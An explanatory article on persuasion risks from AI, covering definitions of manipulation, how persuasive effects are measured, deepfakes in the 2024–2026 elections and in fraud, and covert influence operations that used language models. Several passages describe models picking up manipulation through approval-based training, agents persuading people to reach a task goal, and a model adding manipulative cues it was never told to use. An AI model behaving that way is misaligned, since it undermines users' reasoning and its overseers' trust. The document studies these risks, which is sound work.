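# Persuasion risks from AI: deepfakes, disinformation and models that persuade

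## What persuasion is, and whose goal it serves

AI persuasion means changing people's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour through AI-generated communication. It includes practices that have little in common technically. A campaign can publish a deepfake, an image, recording or video made or altered with AI to misrepresent a real person or event. A government agency can use AI to write thousands of posts under invented names. A chatbot can argue with a voter for ten minutes and answer each objection. A chatbot may also push its user towards a belief without anyone asking it to, because of how its developer trained it or because doing so helps it finish a task.

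Some persuasion is welcome, and people pay for coaching that will talk them into exercising. But *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why conversation with a machine carries new risks: the system can adjust its approach to each reply, a long exchange can persuade a person in steps too small to notice, and no human reviews the vast number of conversations.

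Most of these systems are language models, programs that calculate which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next in a text. They write whole replies by adding a fragment and repeating the calculation. A model learns to do this from an enormous body of text, which includes sales letters and novels about swindlers. The developer then applies post-training, a further round of training that shapes how the model behaves. In one common method, people rate the model's replies, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and the developer adjusts the language model until its replies earn higher predicted scores. A developer could instead reward replies for how far they shift opinion. A company that builds a product on the model usually starts every conversation with a system prompt, a set of written instructions about the model's role and task that users generally do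 not see.

### Kinds of influence

Writers disagree about what "persuasion" covers. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses the word only for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as something else. El-Sayed and colleagues count manipulation as a type of persuasion, and Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, restate that classification for use in experiments. The broader definition suits measurement because an attitude scale can show that a person's attitude changed but not what means were used to change it.

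In this scheme, persuasion is any attempt to change a person's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour through communication. Rational persuasion uses facts and reasons that the person can examine and reject. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, or deliberately causing a false belief, is one form of manipulation. Manipulation is related to coercion, which forcibly narrows a person's choices, and to nudging, which rearranges the choices but leaves them all open.

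A shop assistant who wants a customer to buy a five-year warranty with her washing machine can pursue that same aim in several ways. If he tells her how often the machine breaks down, what a repair costs and what the warranty costs, he is persuading her rationally, and she may do the sum and decline. If he remarks that a careful mother would never take the chance, he adds no relevant information and relies on guilt, which is manipulation even though he has said nothing false about the machine. If he invents a breakdown rate, he deceives her. If he hands her an order form with the warranty box already ticked, he nudges her. If he refuses to release a machine she has paid for until she signs, he coerces her.

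A person can manipulate someone by saying only true things. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep another person off a plane and so tells him about recent crashes. The crashes are real, but hearing only about them misleads him about the risk of flying.

Scholars disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. Carroll and colleagues think it probably does. They argue that a person who knows of the influence and assents to it is being persuaded, while one who knows and does not assent is being coerced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) lists cases that are difficult for that view. Nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are hard to miss, and most people would still call them manipulative. The customer in the shop may also see the purpose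 of the remark about careful mothers. A definition based on weakened reasoning fits her case better, but it needs a way to tell which appeals to emotion weaken reasoning. For example, graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body may give an adult no new information, yet they are not obviously manipulation.

Nudges are also a borderline case. El-Sayed and colleagues count default options and decoys among the mechanisms of AI persuasion, while Akbulut and colleagues distinguish nudging from manipulation. Real exchanges also mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client about his body in the same session, and they concede that the two are hard to separate in practice.

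### Process harm and outcome harm

Manipulation can wrong a person even if it leaves them better off. El-Sayed and colleagues therefore separate process harm, the damage that manipulation does to someone's autonomy or reasoning, from outcome harm, the damage that follows from what the person then believes or does. If a salesperson guilts a customer into buying a warranty for a washing machine, she suffers process harm even if the machine later breaks and the warranty saves her money. If the machine never breaks, she also suffers outcome harm, because she has spent money on a warranty she didn't need.

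The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a harder case, in which a man manipulates a friend into keeping to her own decision to leave an abusive partner. Many people would think he was justified but would still prefer that he had done it honestly, which suggests that the method matters in itself. This is the common view among philosophers, but some disagree. Shlomo Cohen, whose book the Encyclopedia reviews, denies that manipulation is even typically bad, because much of tact and social ease consists of it.

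On this account, rational persuasion does no process harm, but its outcome can still be harmful. One reason is that people may lack a relevant fact. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, someone has good reason to give a child a nutritious meal and no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Another reason is that advice that is sound in general can harm particular people. An accurate argument for a healthier diet may trigger an eating disorder in one listener, and counting calories helps one person but harms another who is already underweight. A model that gives the same true argument to millions of users will reach both people it helps and people it harms.

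El-Sayed and colleagues add that reasons, even correct ones, do not count as rational persuasion if the listener cannot follow the language or technical vocabulary they are given in. They class this as manipulation in disguise. Whether a reply full of accurate figures counts as rational persuasion therefore depends on who is reading it.

Process harm and outcome harm require different evidence. Researchers can look for process harm in a transcript before a company releases the model, but to assess outcome harm they have to find out what happened to people. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure both propensity, which is how often a model's replies contain manipulative cues such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, and efficacy, which is how often people's beliefs or behaviour change. They call the latter *persuasive* efficacy because someone who changed her mind may have responded to a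 manipulative cue or to a good reason in the same conversation.

### Four sources of the aim

The shop assistant's aim is his own, or his employer's. With a machine the aim can come from four places.

The most obvious source of a persuasive goal is a human prompter, who instructs a model to write propaganda or to talk a stranger into an investment. The goal can also come from the company that deploys the model. It can write a system prompt that favours its own products, or design a companion app so that users find it hard to leave, and in these cases the user is the target. Whether the goal comes from a prompter or a company, a human chooses it and the model carries it out, so both are directed persuasion.

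Training can also produce an aim to persuade that nobody chose. If developers reward replies that human raters approve of, training reinforces whatever wins approval, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this includes manipulation. They suggest that the authoritative tone of many wrong answers may be an example, because raters may have approved of the confidence and missed the error. In their terms, a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward during training. They define intent more strictly, requiring that the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.

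Intent in that sense distinguishes the fourth source, a goal that the model pursues as an agent. An agent is a model that receives a task and tools and works through many steps with little supervision. If its task is to get a contract approved by Friday and one official has doubts, changing the official's mind becomes a step in the plan, although no one asked for persuasion. Agentic persuasion is persuasion that a model takes up because influencing people serves a goal it is pursuing. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction between a model that follows orders to persuade and one that persuades in pursuit of a goal. Its own test covers the first kind and counts attempts to persuade, whether or not they succeed.

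General surveys of AI risk tend to focus on people who misuse AI. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and places influence and manipulation under malicious use. That category fits propaganda made with AI, but persuasion that arises from a training reward or an agent's plan looks more like a malfunction.

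The source of the goal matters first for blame. Someone who orders propaganda is responsible for it in the ordinary way. Where no one gave an order, a court might still impute an intention, and *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists where it might look: the designers, the product, the user, or the system's foreseeable effect. Relying on foreseeable effect would resemble liability for negligence. Imputing intention gets harder as the system acts more independently of its makers. A prior question is whether a system without human intentions can manipulate at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several answers: drop intent from the definition, deny that such a system manipulates, or fault a designer who took too little care to prevent it. Carroll and colleagues do speak of a system's intent, but they insist that this takes no responsibility away from the people who built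 it.

Each kind of persuasion is also detected differently. A provider can search its logs for requests for propaganda. A company holds its own system prompt, which an investigator could demand to see but a user normally cannot. Training for approval leaves no instruction to find, so detecting its effects means comparing many conversations and checking whether the replies flatter or reassure more than the facts allow. Detecting persuasion by an agent means connecting what it told somebody with what it was trying to get done, and the two may be far apart in a long record.

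A model that refuses improper requests offers some protection against a malicious prompter, but it offers none against a bad training reward, because then there is no request to refuse. The developer has to change the training. Carroll and colleagues mention that the incentive could be removed by restricting the system's actions so that they do not affect people, or by penalising influence heavily in the reward. Either would make these systems less useful, since much of their value lies in influencing people. For example, a program that orders mathematics exercises is useful only if it changes what pupils believe about mathematics.

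The four sources overlap. In the most instructive case, a human sets the goal and the model introduces the manipulation. In one condition of their experiments, Akbulut and colleagues gave a model the covert goal of persuading the participant of a certain view and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive. They did not tell it to manipulate, but some of its replies contained manipulative cues. This is directed persuasion because a human set the goal, but a search of the system prompt for an instruction to manipulate would have found nothing.

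### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

A conversation has changed someone's mind if she now thinks something different from what she would have thought without it. Nobody can observe what she would have thought, so experiments compare two groups of people. Participants first rate their agreement with a statement, usually from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each of them to a treated group, which talks to the model, or a control group, which does not. Everyone then rates the statement again, and in some studies the researchers follow up with both groups weeks later.

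Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, in temperament and prior opinion as well as in age. If people chose for themselves whether to talk to the model, the curious and the undecided might flock to it, and their openness would pass for the model's skill. The control group absorbs whatever else moves opinion in the meantime, such as the news or simply answering the same question twice. The persuasive effect is then a subtraction:

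effect = mean final attitude of the treated group − mean final attitude of the control group

Here is an invented example, with 1,000 people in each group and the statement "The city should close its centre to cars".

| Mean agreement (0–100) | Before | Straight after | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated group | 40 | 52 | 47 |
| Control group | 40 | 43 | 43 |
| Difference | 0 | 9 | 4 |

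The treated group rose by 12 points, but the control group rose by 3 without any conversation, so the effect was 9 points. A month later it was 4 points, less than half the original effect. A study without a follow-up would have measured only the 9-point effect.

The measured effect also depends on what the control group does. Akbulut and colleagues had theirs read cards that argued for one side, so their design measures what the model adds beyond one-sided cards. That effect will tend to be smaller than one measured against people who read nothing relevant.

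Points on the scale are the easiest unit to picture, but many studies report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread around their average. If answers about the city centre have a standard deviation of 30 points, the 9-point effect is 9/30, or 0.3 standard deviations. On a question where people mostly agree and the standard deviation is 15, the same 9 points would be 0.6. Researchers can use this unit to compare studies that used different scales, but it makes a shift look larger where opinion was already uniform. How far to trust the result depends on both the spread and the number of people in each group. With a standard deviation of 30, chance alone would often produce a 9-point gap between groups of 20 people, but almost never between groups of 1,000.

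Neither unit shows how many people changed sides. An average of 9 points can mean that everyone moved by 9, or that one person in ten moved by 90 and the rest didn't move. Even if everyone moves up by 9, they all cross the midpoint if they started at 45, but none do if they started at 20. Some researchers therefore count the crossings. Akbulut and colleagues record a "belief flip" when a participant starts on the opposite side of 50 from the model's goal and finishes on the same side as the goal.

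Suppose that 600 people in each invented group began below 50, and that 120 of those who talked to the model finished above 50, compared with 48 in the control group. The shares are 20% and 8%, a difference of 12 percentage points. Akbulut and colleagues report such results as odds ratios. The odds here are 120 to 480 in the treated group and 48 to 552 in the control group, so the odds ratio is about 2.9. An odds ratio of 2.9 sounds more dramatic than 12 percentage points, but both describe the same 72 additional people out of 600.

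## Deepfakes and their effect on belief

Someone who publishes a deepfake wants other people to accept a false record of an event or statement. They need source material to copy, a model that can generate the fake, somewhere to release it, an audience, and viewers who believe what they see. The attempt can fail at any of these steps, and AI has helped much more with the early steps than the later ones.

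### From source material to audience

The source material for a deepfake is usually a photograph or a recording of the target's voice, and politicians and company directors have published plenty of both. A voice-cloning system, trained on recordings of many speakers, converts a short sample of the target's speech into numbers that describe the voice. It can then turn any text into speech with those characteristics.

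In most older deepfake videos, a program replaced an actor's face with the target's, frame by frame, and kept the actor's expressions. The rest of the picture was real footage. Current video models generate the whole scene. They typically start from random noise and remove it in many small steps until the frames match a written description. The user can also supply a photograph as the first frame, and the model animates the person in it.

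In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven such models to build a test set of clips of people speaking in public. On one data-centre graphics chip, the fastest of the freely downloadable models took about 3 minutes to make a five-second clip, and the slowest took about 33. The team used four commercial models through a single paid website. Because of the site's rules, they did not use these models to fake official statements, the category with most of the politicians. For casual addresses and studio interviews, the providers rejected six of about 800 requests.

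Making a fake now takes little skill. In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, Ahmed (2026) reports that he and his colleagues at the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, got convincing false election material out of every AI tool they tested. They judged for themselves what was convincing, so the result is stronger evidence that the tools will produce such material than of how many voters would believe it.

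In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that distribution is the bottleneck, since AI makes false content cheaper to produce but no cheaper to distribute. A political campaign can buy advertising and a fraudster needs only the victim's phone number, but someone posting from an unknown account depends on people with large followings to share the clip. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, adds that a fake has to come at the right moment and hold the attention of a fragmented online public.

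Sometimes people are already looking for pictures of a real event when a deepfake of it appears. After a Border Patrol agent shot and killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in early 2026, someone used AI to make a picture of him on his knees with a pistol pointed at his head. Mainstream news media and at least one American lawmaker circulated it, according to Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool*.

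### Telling a fake from a recording

Most people are poor at spotting deepfakes. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. An abstract of the review under its earlier title, *As good as chance*, gives an average accuracy of 55.5%, with an uncertainty interval of 48.9% to 62.1%. That interval includes 50%, the score expected from guessing. Participants did best on audio (62.1%) and worst on text (52.0%), but the intervals overlap too much for the ranking to be reliable.

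The searches for that review ended in October 2024, and video models have improved a lot since. Shykula and colleagues showed people silent five-second clips and asked which were real. Participants identified 52.6% of the new AI videos as fake, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two recent collections that rely more on altered faces and synthetic talking heads.

Participants in a study by Shykula and colleagues could tell AI videos from real ones to some extent. They called 52.6% of the AI videos fake and recognised 76.0% of the real videos, calling the other 24% fake. Someone who was guessing would call the same share of each fake. With equal numbers of real and AI videos, the participants would have been right about 64% of the time. Shykula and colleagues describe the 52.6% as near chance, which is a little misleading because it doesn't take into account how rarely participants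 called real videos fake.

That is much less useful in a social media feed, where most clips are presumably genuine. Suppose a feed of 10,000 clips contains 100 fakes and viewers do as well as they did in this test. They would flag about 53 of the fakes and 2,376 genuine clips, so about 98% of the clips they flagged would be genuine. Telling people to be more suspicious would catch more fakes, but it would also discredit more real footage unless it made them better at telling the two apart.

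In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) report the same kind of error. Their participants judged 18 real and 18 AI-generated videos. They were right 60% of the time and often mistook natural scenery for AI.

People detect deepfakes somewhat better with training or other help. In the studies that Diel and colleagues pooled, accuracy rose to 65.1% when participants got feedback on their answers, got help from AI, or saw fakes with exaggerated flaws. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, put the figure for such experiments at 62.2% and advise caution about its practical relevance.

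Laboratory tests differ from ordinary life in ways that can make fakes easier or harder to detect. Participants know that some of the clips are fake, a warning hardly anyone gets when watching a video on their phone. But they also lack clues that people normally have, such as who posted the clip and whether any newspaper reports the same event. Sound can also make detection easier or harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time, but adds that fakes combining video, audio and text seem easier to detect than fake text or audio alone.

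Detection software is not yet reliable on new AI-generated videos. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors that their developers had trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. They scored each detector by how often it rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video, so guessing would score 50%. One detector scored 94.3% on a collection of face swaps and talking faces but 49.8% on the new videos. The best score on the new videos was 69.7%. The detectors had probably learned to look for traces of face manipulation that a wholly generated scene does not contain. Newer training data might help until the next video generators come out. Ahmed reports that most general-purpose chatbots also failed to recognise AI-generated images, including some they had produced themselves.

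### Whether a video persuades more than a headline

Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) found in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* that deepfake videos of political scandals convinced about as many people as the same kind of false story told in an audio recording or a written headline. They worked with industry partners and a professional actor to make new deepfakes of scandals that never happened. More than 40% of a representative American sample believed the videos, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. Watching a deepfake worsened people's opinion of its target by about as much as other fake news or a negative campaign advertisement did.

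An early version of the study was circulating by 2021, so its videos predate the models whose output people now find hardest to detect. A better fake might be more convincing than a headline today. But viewers have also had five more years to learn that video can be fabricated, and it is hard to say which change matters more without repeating the experiment.

Another experiment used a well-known deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. Two groups saw clips edited to hide that they were fake, and a third saw the full video, which goes on to explain how deepfakes work. *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*, published in Good Authority, reports that the edited clips were no more likely than the full video to convince people that Obama had really said it, but left many more people unsure.

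One reason deepfakes are no more effective than a line of text, despite being more vivid, may be that they contain no argument. A voter might like her mayor but think that any mayor who accepts bribes should go. A fake video of the mayor pocketing an envelope can turn her against him by giving her false evidence of bribery, which she already objects to. A headline can have the same effect if she trusts the newspaper. In the terms of the previous section, this is deception. It fails if she doubts the recording, finds better evidence against it, or would vote for the mayor whatever he had done.

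Philosophers disagree about whether recordings have a special role as evidence. Regina Rini sees them as a backstop for testimony, which we can trust partly because a recording might confirm or disprove it. She argues that deepfakes weaken this check. Sorell denies that recordings have this unique role. He treats deepfakes as one source of misinformation among others and argues that they do not override everything else a person knows. Barari and colleagues' results fit Sorell's view better, at least for politics, where viewers have plenty of other information about the people on screen.

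### What people expected of the 2024 elections

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 2023, an audio clip appeared online in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal opposition party, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to buy votes. Both said it was fake. The legally required campaign silence had already begun, which made the clip harder to rebut, and Šimečka's party came second. Some commentators abroad concluded from this order of events that a deepfake had swung the election, but they had no measurement of how many voters had heard the clip, believed it and changed their vote.

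Forecasts for 2024 were similar. In January the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* recounts that Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to an atomic bomb that could change how people vote. The computer scientist Hany Farid was more careful. In Farid and McIsaac (2024), *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?*, he made a forecast that no later count could refute, writing that AI misinformation would definitely have an effect but that nobody knew how large.

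An early case that seemed to confirm the forecasts came in January 2024, when up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters received an automated call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. A New Orleans street magician had made the audio for a political consultant, and he said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant $6 million, and a jury acquitted him of criminal charges in New Hampshire in June 2025. Biden won the primary, and nobody knows how many people stayed home because of the call. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the call could work only on people who believed the president was phoning them personally to ask them not to vote.

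Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases in *WIRED*'s collection of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. For each case, they asked whether anyone had meant to deceive and, if so, how much it would have cost to make something similar without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor.

In 39 of the 78 cases, they found no intent to deceive. The most common of these uses was campaigning. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. They estimate that each of the other 39, which were deceptive, could have been made without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars. Four cases in the database were financial scams that used videos of politicians.

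Older methods were also far more common. A "cheap fake" is misleading media made with ordinary editing, actors or footage of another event. In one, an editor cut one word from a speech by the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the News Literacy Project, which found that cheap fakes were used seven times as often as AI-generated content in the misinformation it documented about the American election.

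This evidence has weaknesses. The two authors had already predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation disaster, and they judged the intent behind each case themselves. Seventy-eight cases is a small number for a year of elections worldwide, and they concede that the database may have missed many. The difference between $1 and a few hundred dollars also matters to somebody who wants a thousand versions. Still, a similar list from the German Marshall Fund had only 133 entries, and other reviews reached compatible conclusions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* finds that other factors, including politicians' willingness to lie, largely overshadowed AI. Tech Policy Press reports that the Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results.

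Kapoor and Narayanan explain the outcome by demand. People look for information that fits what they already believe, and they are less sceptical when they find it. A crude fake is enough to convince a partisan who wants it to be true, and even a polished one is unlikely to convince somebody on the other side. On this account, better generators change little because most people who believe political fakes had already made up their minds. The fakes can still do harm. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist who tracks political deepfakes, told PolitiFact that they seemed quite effective at stirring up partisan hostility and cementing false impressions of candidates.

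### The elections of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake television bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that she was withdrawing. She still won by a wide margin.

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were a much larger test, because campaigns had started to openly run paid ads made with AI. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 AI ads by May. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) gives a count of 164 by early September. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that the group had found close to 300 by the last weekend before the vote, and that sponsors had spent more than $187 million on them, compared with about $50,000 in 2024. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans.

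These figures include any ad that the Wesleyan Media Project can confirm was made or enhanced with AI, whether or not it was deceptive. The project warns that it must be missing some. Many of the ads were cartoonish. One showed the Michigan Democrat Abdul El-Sayed and his allies hiding in a Trojan horse. In Georgia, a Republican candidate for governor showed his primary opponents shooting wildly into the air, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026).

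Others looked like recordings. The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* describes a Republican ad in which James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, seems to tell the camera that radicalised white men are the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat. He had written those words in old social media posts but never filmed the video, and a small label in the corner marked it as AI-generated. In Georgia, a Republican challenger's campaign used a deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff saying he had only ever seen a farm on Instagram.

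In March, strategists and experts told The Straits Times that the AI-generated political ads appeared to be effective. By the end of November, strategists told NHPR that the ads had not made much difference (*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, 2026). Talarico and El-Sayed both won, and the Democrats won nationally by a landslide.

Neither verdict rests on a measured effect. Polls had predicted a Democratic victory, so the party that bought most of the AI ads was going to do badly anyway, and it might have done slightly worse without them. One could also pick a case that points the other way, such as that of the Texas Republican Ken Paxton, whose supporters ran an AI ad showing his primary opponent dancing with an unpopular Democrat. Paxton won that primary before losing to Talarico. Measuring the ads' effect would require a control group,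 but the results do show that $187 million of AI advertising was not enough to rescue a party from an unfavourable year.

The ads may even have hurt the people who paid for them. CNA reports that many showed scenes too absurd to believe and that voters may have seen them as manipulative. Al Bayan's *AI Videos Ignite the American Elections* cites a poll reported by the *Washington Post* in which about nine in ten likely voters said it was unacceptable to show opponents saying things they had not said, even with a disclosure. Talarico used the fakes to attack his opponents' honesty. But voters have long told pollsters that they dislike negative advertising, and people can still be influenced by an ad they disapprove of.

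### Why fraud and harassment are easier

In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup joined a video call with what looked like the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues. All of them were deepfakes. The employee made 15 transfers worth about 200 million Hong Kong dollars, or roughly US$25 million.

The fraudsters had to convince only one employee, and only until he moved the money. The instruction seemed to come from someone whose orders he would normally follow, and he had no political loyalty that would make him doubt it. No rival campaign or newspaper was watching the call, and the money was gone by the time he learned the truth. A fake aimed at an election has to convince thousands of people who already have opinions and hear from other sources, and keep them convinced until they vote.

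Low cost and realism also matter more in fraud. A criminal can try a thousand companies and profit if one pays. Kapoor and Narayanan exclude scams from their argument about political misinformation, and they accept that more sophisticated videos could be more convincing in scams.

Harassment may work even if nobody believes the fake. Kapoor and Narayanan list sexual images made without a person's consent among the real dangers of AI. Such an image can humiliate its target even when everyone who sees it knows it is fake, so the harasser can skip the most difficult step, which is convincing people. No experiment has directly compared fraud, harassment and electoral deception, and most failed fraud attempts go unreported. The argument that they differ rests on how many people a fake has to convince and what those people have to do afterwards.

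### The liar's dividend

Deepfakes can also affect whether people believe real recordings. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes* explains that once people know realistic fakes exist, a politician caught on a real recording can more plausibly call it a fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for this effect.

In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) summarise five survey experiments on whether politicians benefit from falsely claiming that real scandals are fake. They described real scandals to more than 15,000 American adults and varied how the politician responded. Politicians who falsely claimed that the story was fake gained more support across the political spectrum than those who did not. People were less inclined to accept the false claim when the evidence was a video than when it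 was a written report.

At the time of those experiments, video still protected the truth to some degree, but it may do so less now. The 2026 tests suggest that people already reject a good deal of genuine footage, and a politician who dismisses a real video as a deepfake is more believable when everyone has seen convincing fakes. Saifuddin Ahmed, who studies deepfakes at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told CNA that the bigger threat is a slow loss of trust in institutions, which election results cannot capture. Nobody seems to have repeated the video experiments with people who lived through the 2026 campaign.

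Who benefits probably depends on partisanship. In a follow-up task, Barari and colleagues mixed real political clips with fakes and asked people to tell them apart. Participants often dismissed a real video as a deepfake when it showed a politician of their own party in a scandal.

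## Disinformation campaigns run with language models

In a covert influence operation, people try to sway public opinion or political decisions while hiding who they are. Many of these operations spread disinformation, which means false claims circulated deliberately, but sometimes only the speaker's identity is false. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a campaign whose operators probably worked for a Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They used ChatGPT to write posts complaining that data centres were raising American electricity bills. The posts linked to genuine news stories but appeared to come from Americans who did not exist.

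Disinformation campaigns are older than language models. Russia's Internet Research Agency paid staff to write posts under false names before the 2016 American election, and a language model can now do much of that writing.

### What a model replaces

According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked in October 2025 for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. The user's outline included complaints from invented foreign residents and an effort to stir up anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. The refusal did little to hinder the operators because they already knew which grievances they wanted to exploit.

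Language models save disinformation campaigns the most labour in writing and translation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators who gave ChatGPT instructions in Russian, received posts in English and told it to hide any sign of their nationality. They were promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. The institute's website also carried articles that ChatGPT had not written, one of which called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition government "the Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light.

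AI can also give a fake persona a biography and a face within minutes, but it can't provide a past that stands up to checking. African news sites published articles by a "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library or Norway's research register, and found his photograph on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. The Burke Institute used the names of real experts instead. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports that the Burke Institute's site listed at least three Council experts who had never heard of the institute.

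Every post also needs an account, and platforms try to close accounts that work together. The operators of the data-centre campaign asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage several platforms at once. Such code saves typing but does not make a new account look trustworthy. The campaign against Takaichi lost almost 200 accounts in its first few days, by the user's own count.

Replies make a claim look widely discussed. *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (The Diplomat, 2025) describes Chinese operators who had ChatGPT write comments attacking a Taiwanese game in which players fight the Chinese Communist Party, and then a long article about the backlash. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a commercial network had used its model Claude to write replies for about 100 accounts on Facebook and X and to decide when each account should comment,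 like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral.

In January 2025, Google's threat analysts reported that influence operators were using its Gemini model in similar ways: to do research, create personas, translate text and look for ways to reach more people. Iranian groups accounted for three quarters of this use.

Finally, the operators have to tell a client or superior how well the campaign went. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that Russian operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had not been involved. An Iranian group used a misleading calculation to measure its social media impact. Investigators therefore have to check such reports against what appeared online.

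### Gaining an audience

Improving a post's writing has little effect if few people see it. In an operation that OpenAI named "Fish Food", a user linked to the Russian propaganda network Rybar generated seven posts from a single prompt. Investigators found six of them on X, each under a different account. The most-viewed post had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

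OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI. Comparing six posts can't confirm this, because their wording differed and nobody assigned them to accounts at random. Still, the views differ by a factor of about 2,600 and the follower counts by a factor of about 700. If views rise in proportion to followers, the difference in followers accounts for most of the difference in views.

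Operators with few followers can reach a large audience if popular accounts post their material. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes two fake videos accusing a Democratic Senate candidate, which a Russian group that researchers call Storm-1516 released on 20 October 2026. The account that posted them was a month old and had few followers. Fifteen bots shared the post immediately, and about 12 hours later three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos. One video had roughly 857,000 views within 24 hours. Darren Linvill, who studies foreign propaganda at Clemson University, told KPBS that Russian operators pay influencers much as a company pays them to recommend shoes.

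A different Russian operation, known as Matryoshka or Overload, emails its fakes to journalists and fact-checkers and asks them whether the fakes are real, according to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. An article that debunks a fake still shows it to new people.

The operation also inflates its view counts. UA.News' *Researchers uncover inflated views of fakes about US Democrats* reports a Bloomberg analysis of 130 of the operation's videos and fake newspaper pages. One clip, which falsely accused Senator Amy Klobuchar of receiving suspicious donations, had 155,300 views but only two likes and no reposts. Some clips gained up to 200,000 views in an hour and then abruptly stopped gaining them, whereas views from real people usually tail off gradually. A high view count is therefore weak evidence of reach unless bot views have been excluded.

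### How investigators grade reach

OpenAI grades operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised for the Brookings Institution in 2020 before joining the company. In Category 1, material stays in one community on one platform. In Category 2, it either spreads between communities on one platform or appears on several platforms without spreading further. Category 3 material reaches several communities on several platforms. Material reaches Category 4 when mainstream media pick it up, and Category 5 when politicians or celebrities respond to it or repeat it. An operation reaches Category 6 if it provokes a policy change, violence or a similar concrete response.

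| Operation and apparent origin | Main uses of ChatGPT | Reach that OpenAI found | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Bandwagon; Tech and Tariffs (China) | Comments, images, work reports | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| Bogus Bylines, comments (Iran) | Comments in English and Persian | Usually under 100 likes, views or replies | 2 |
| Burke Institute (Russia) | Promotional posts and replies | Few views; Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers | Low 3 |
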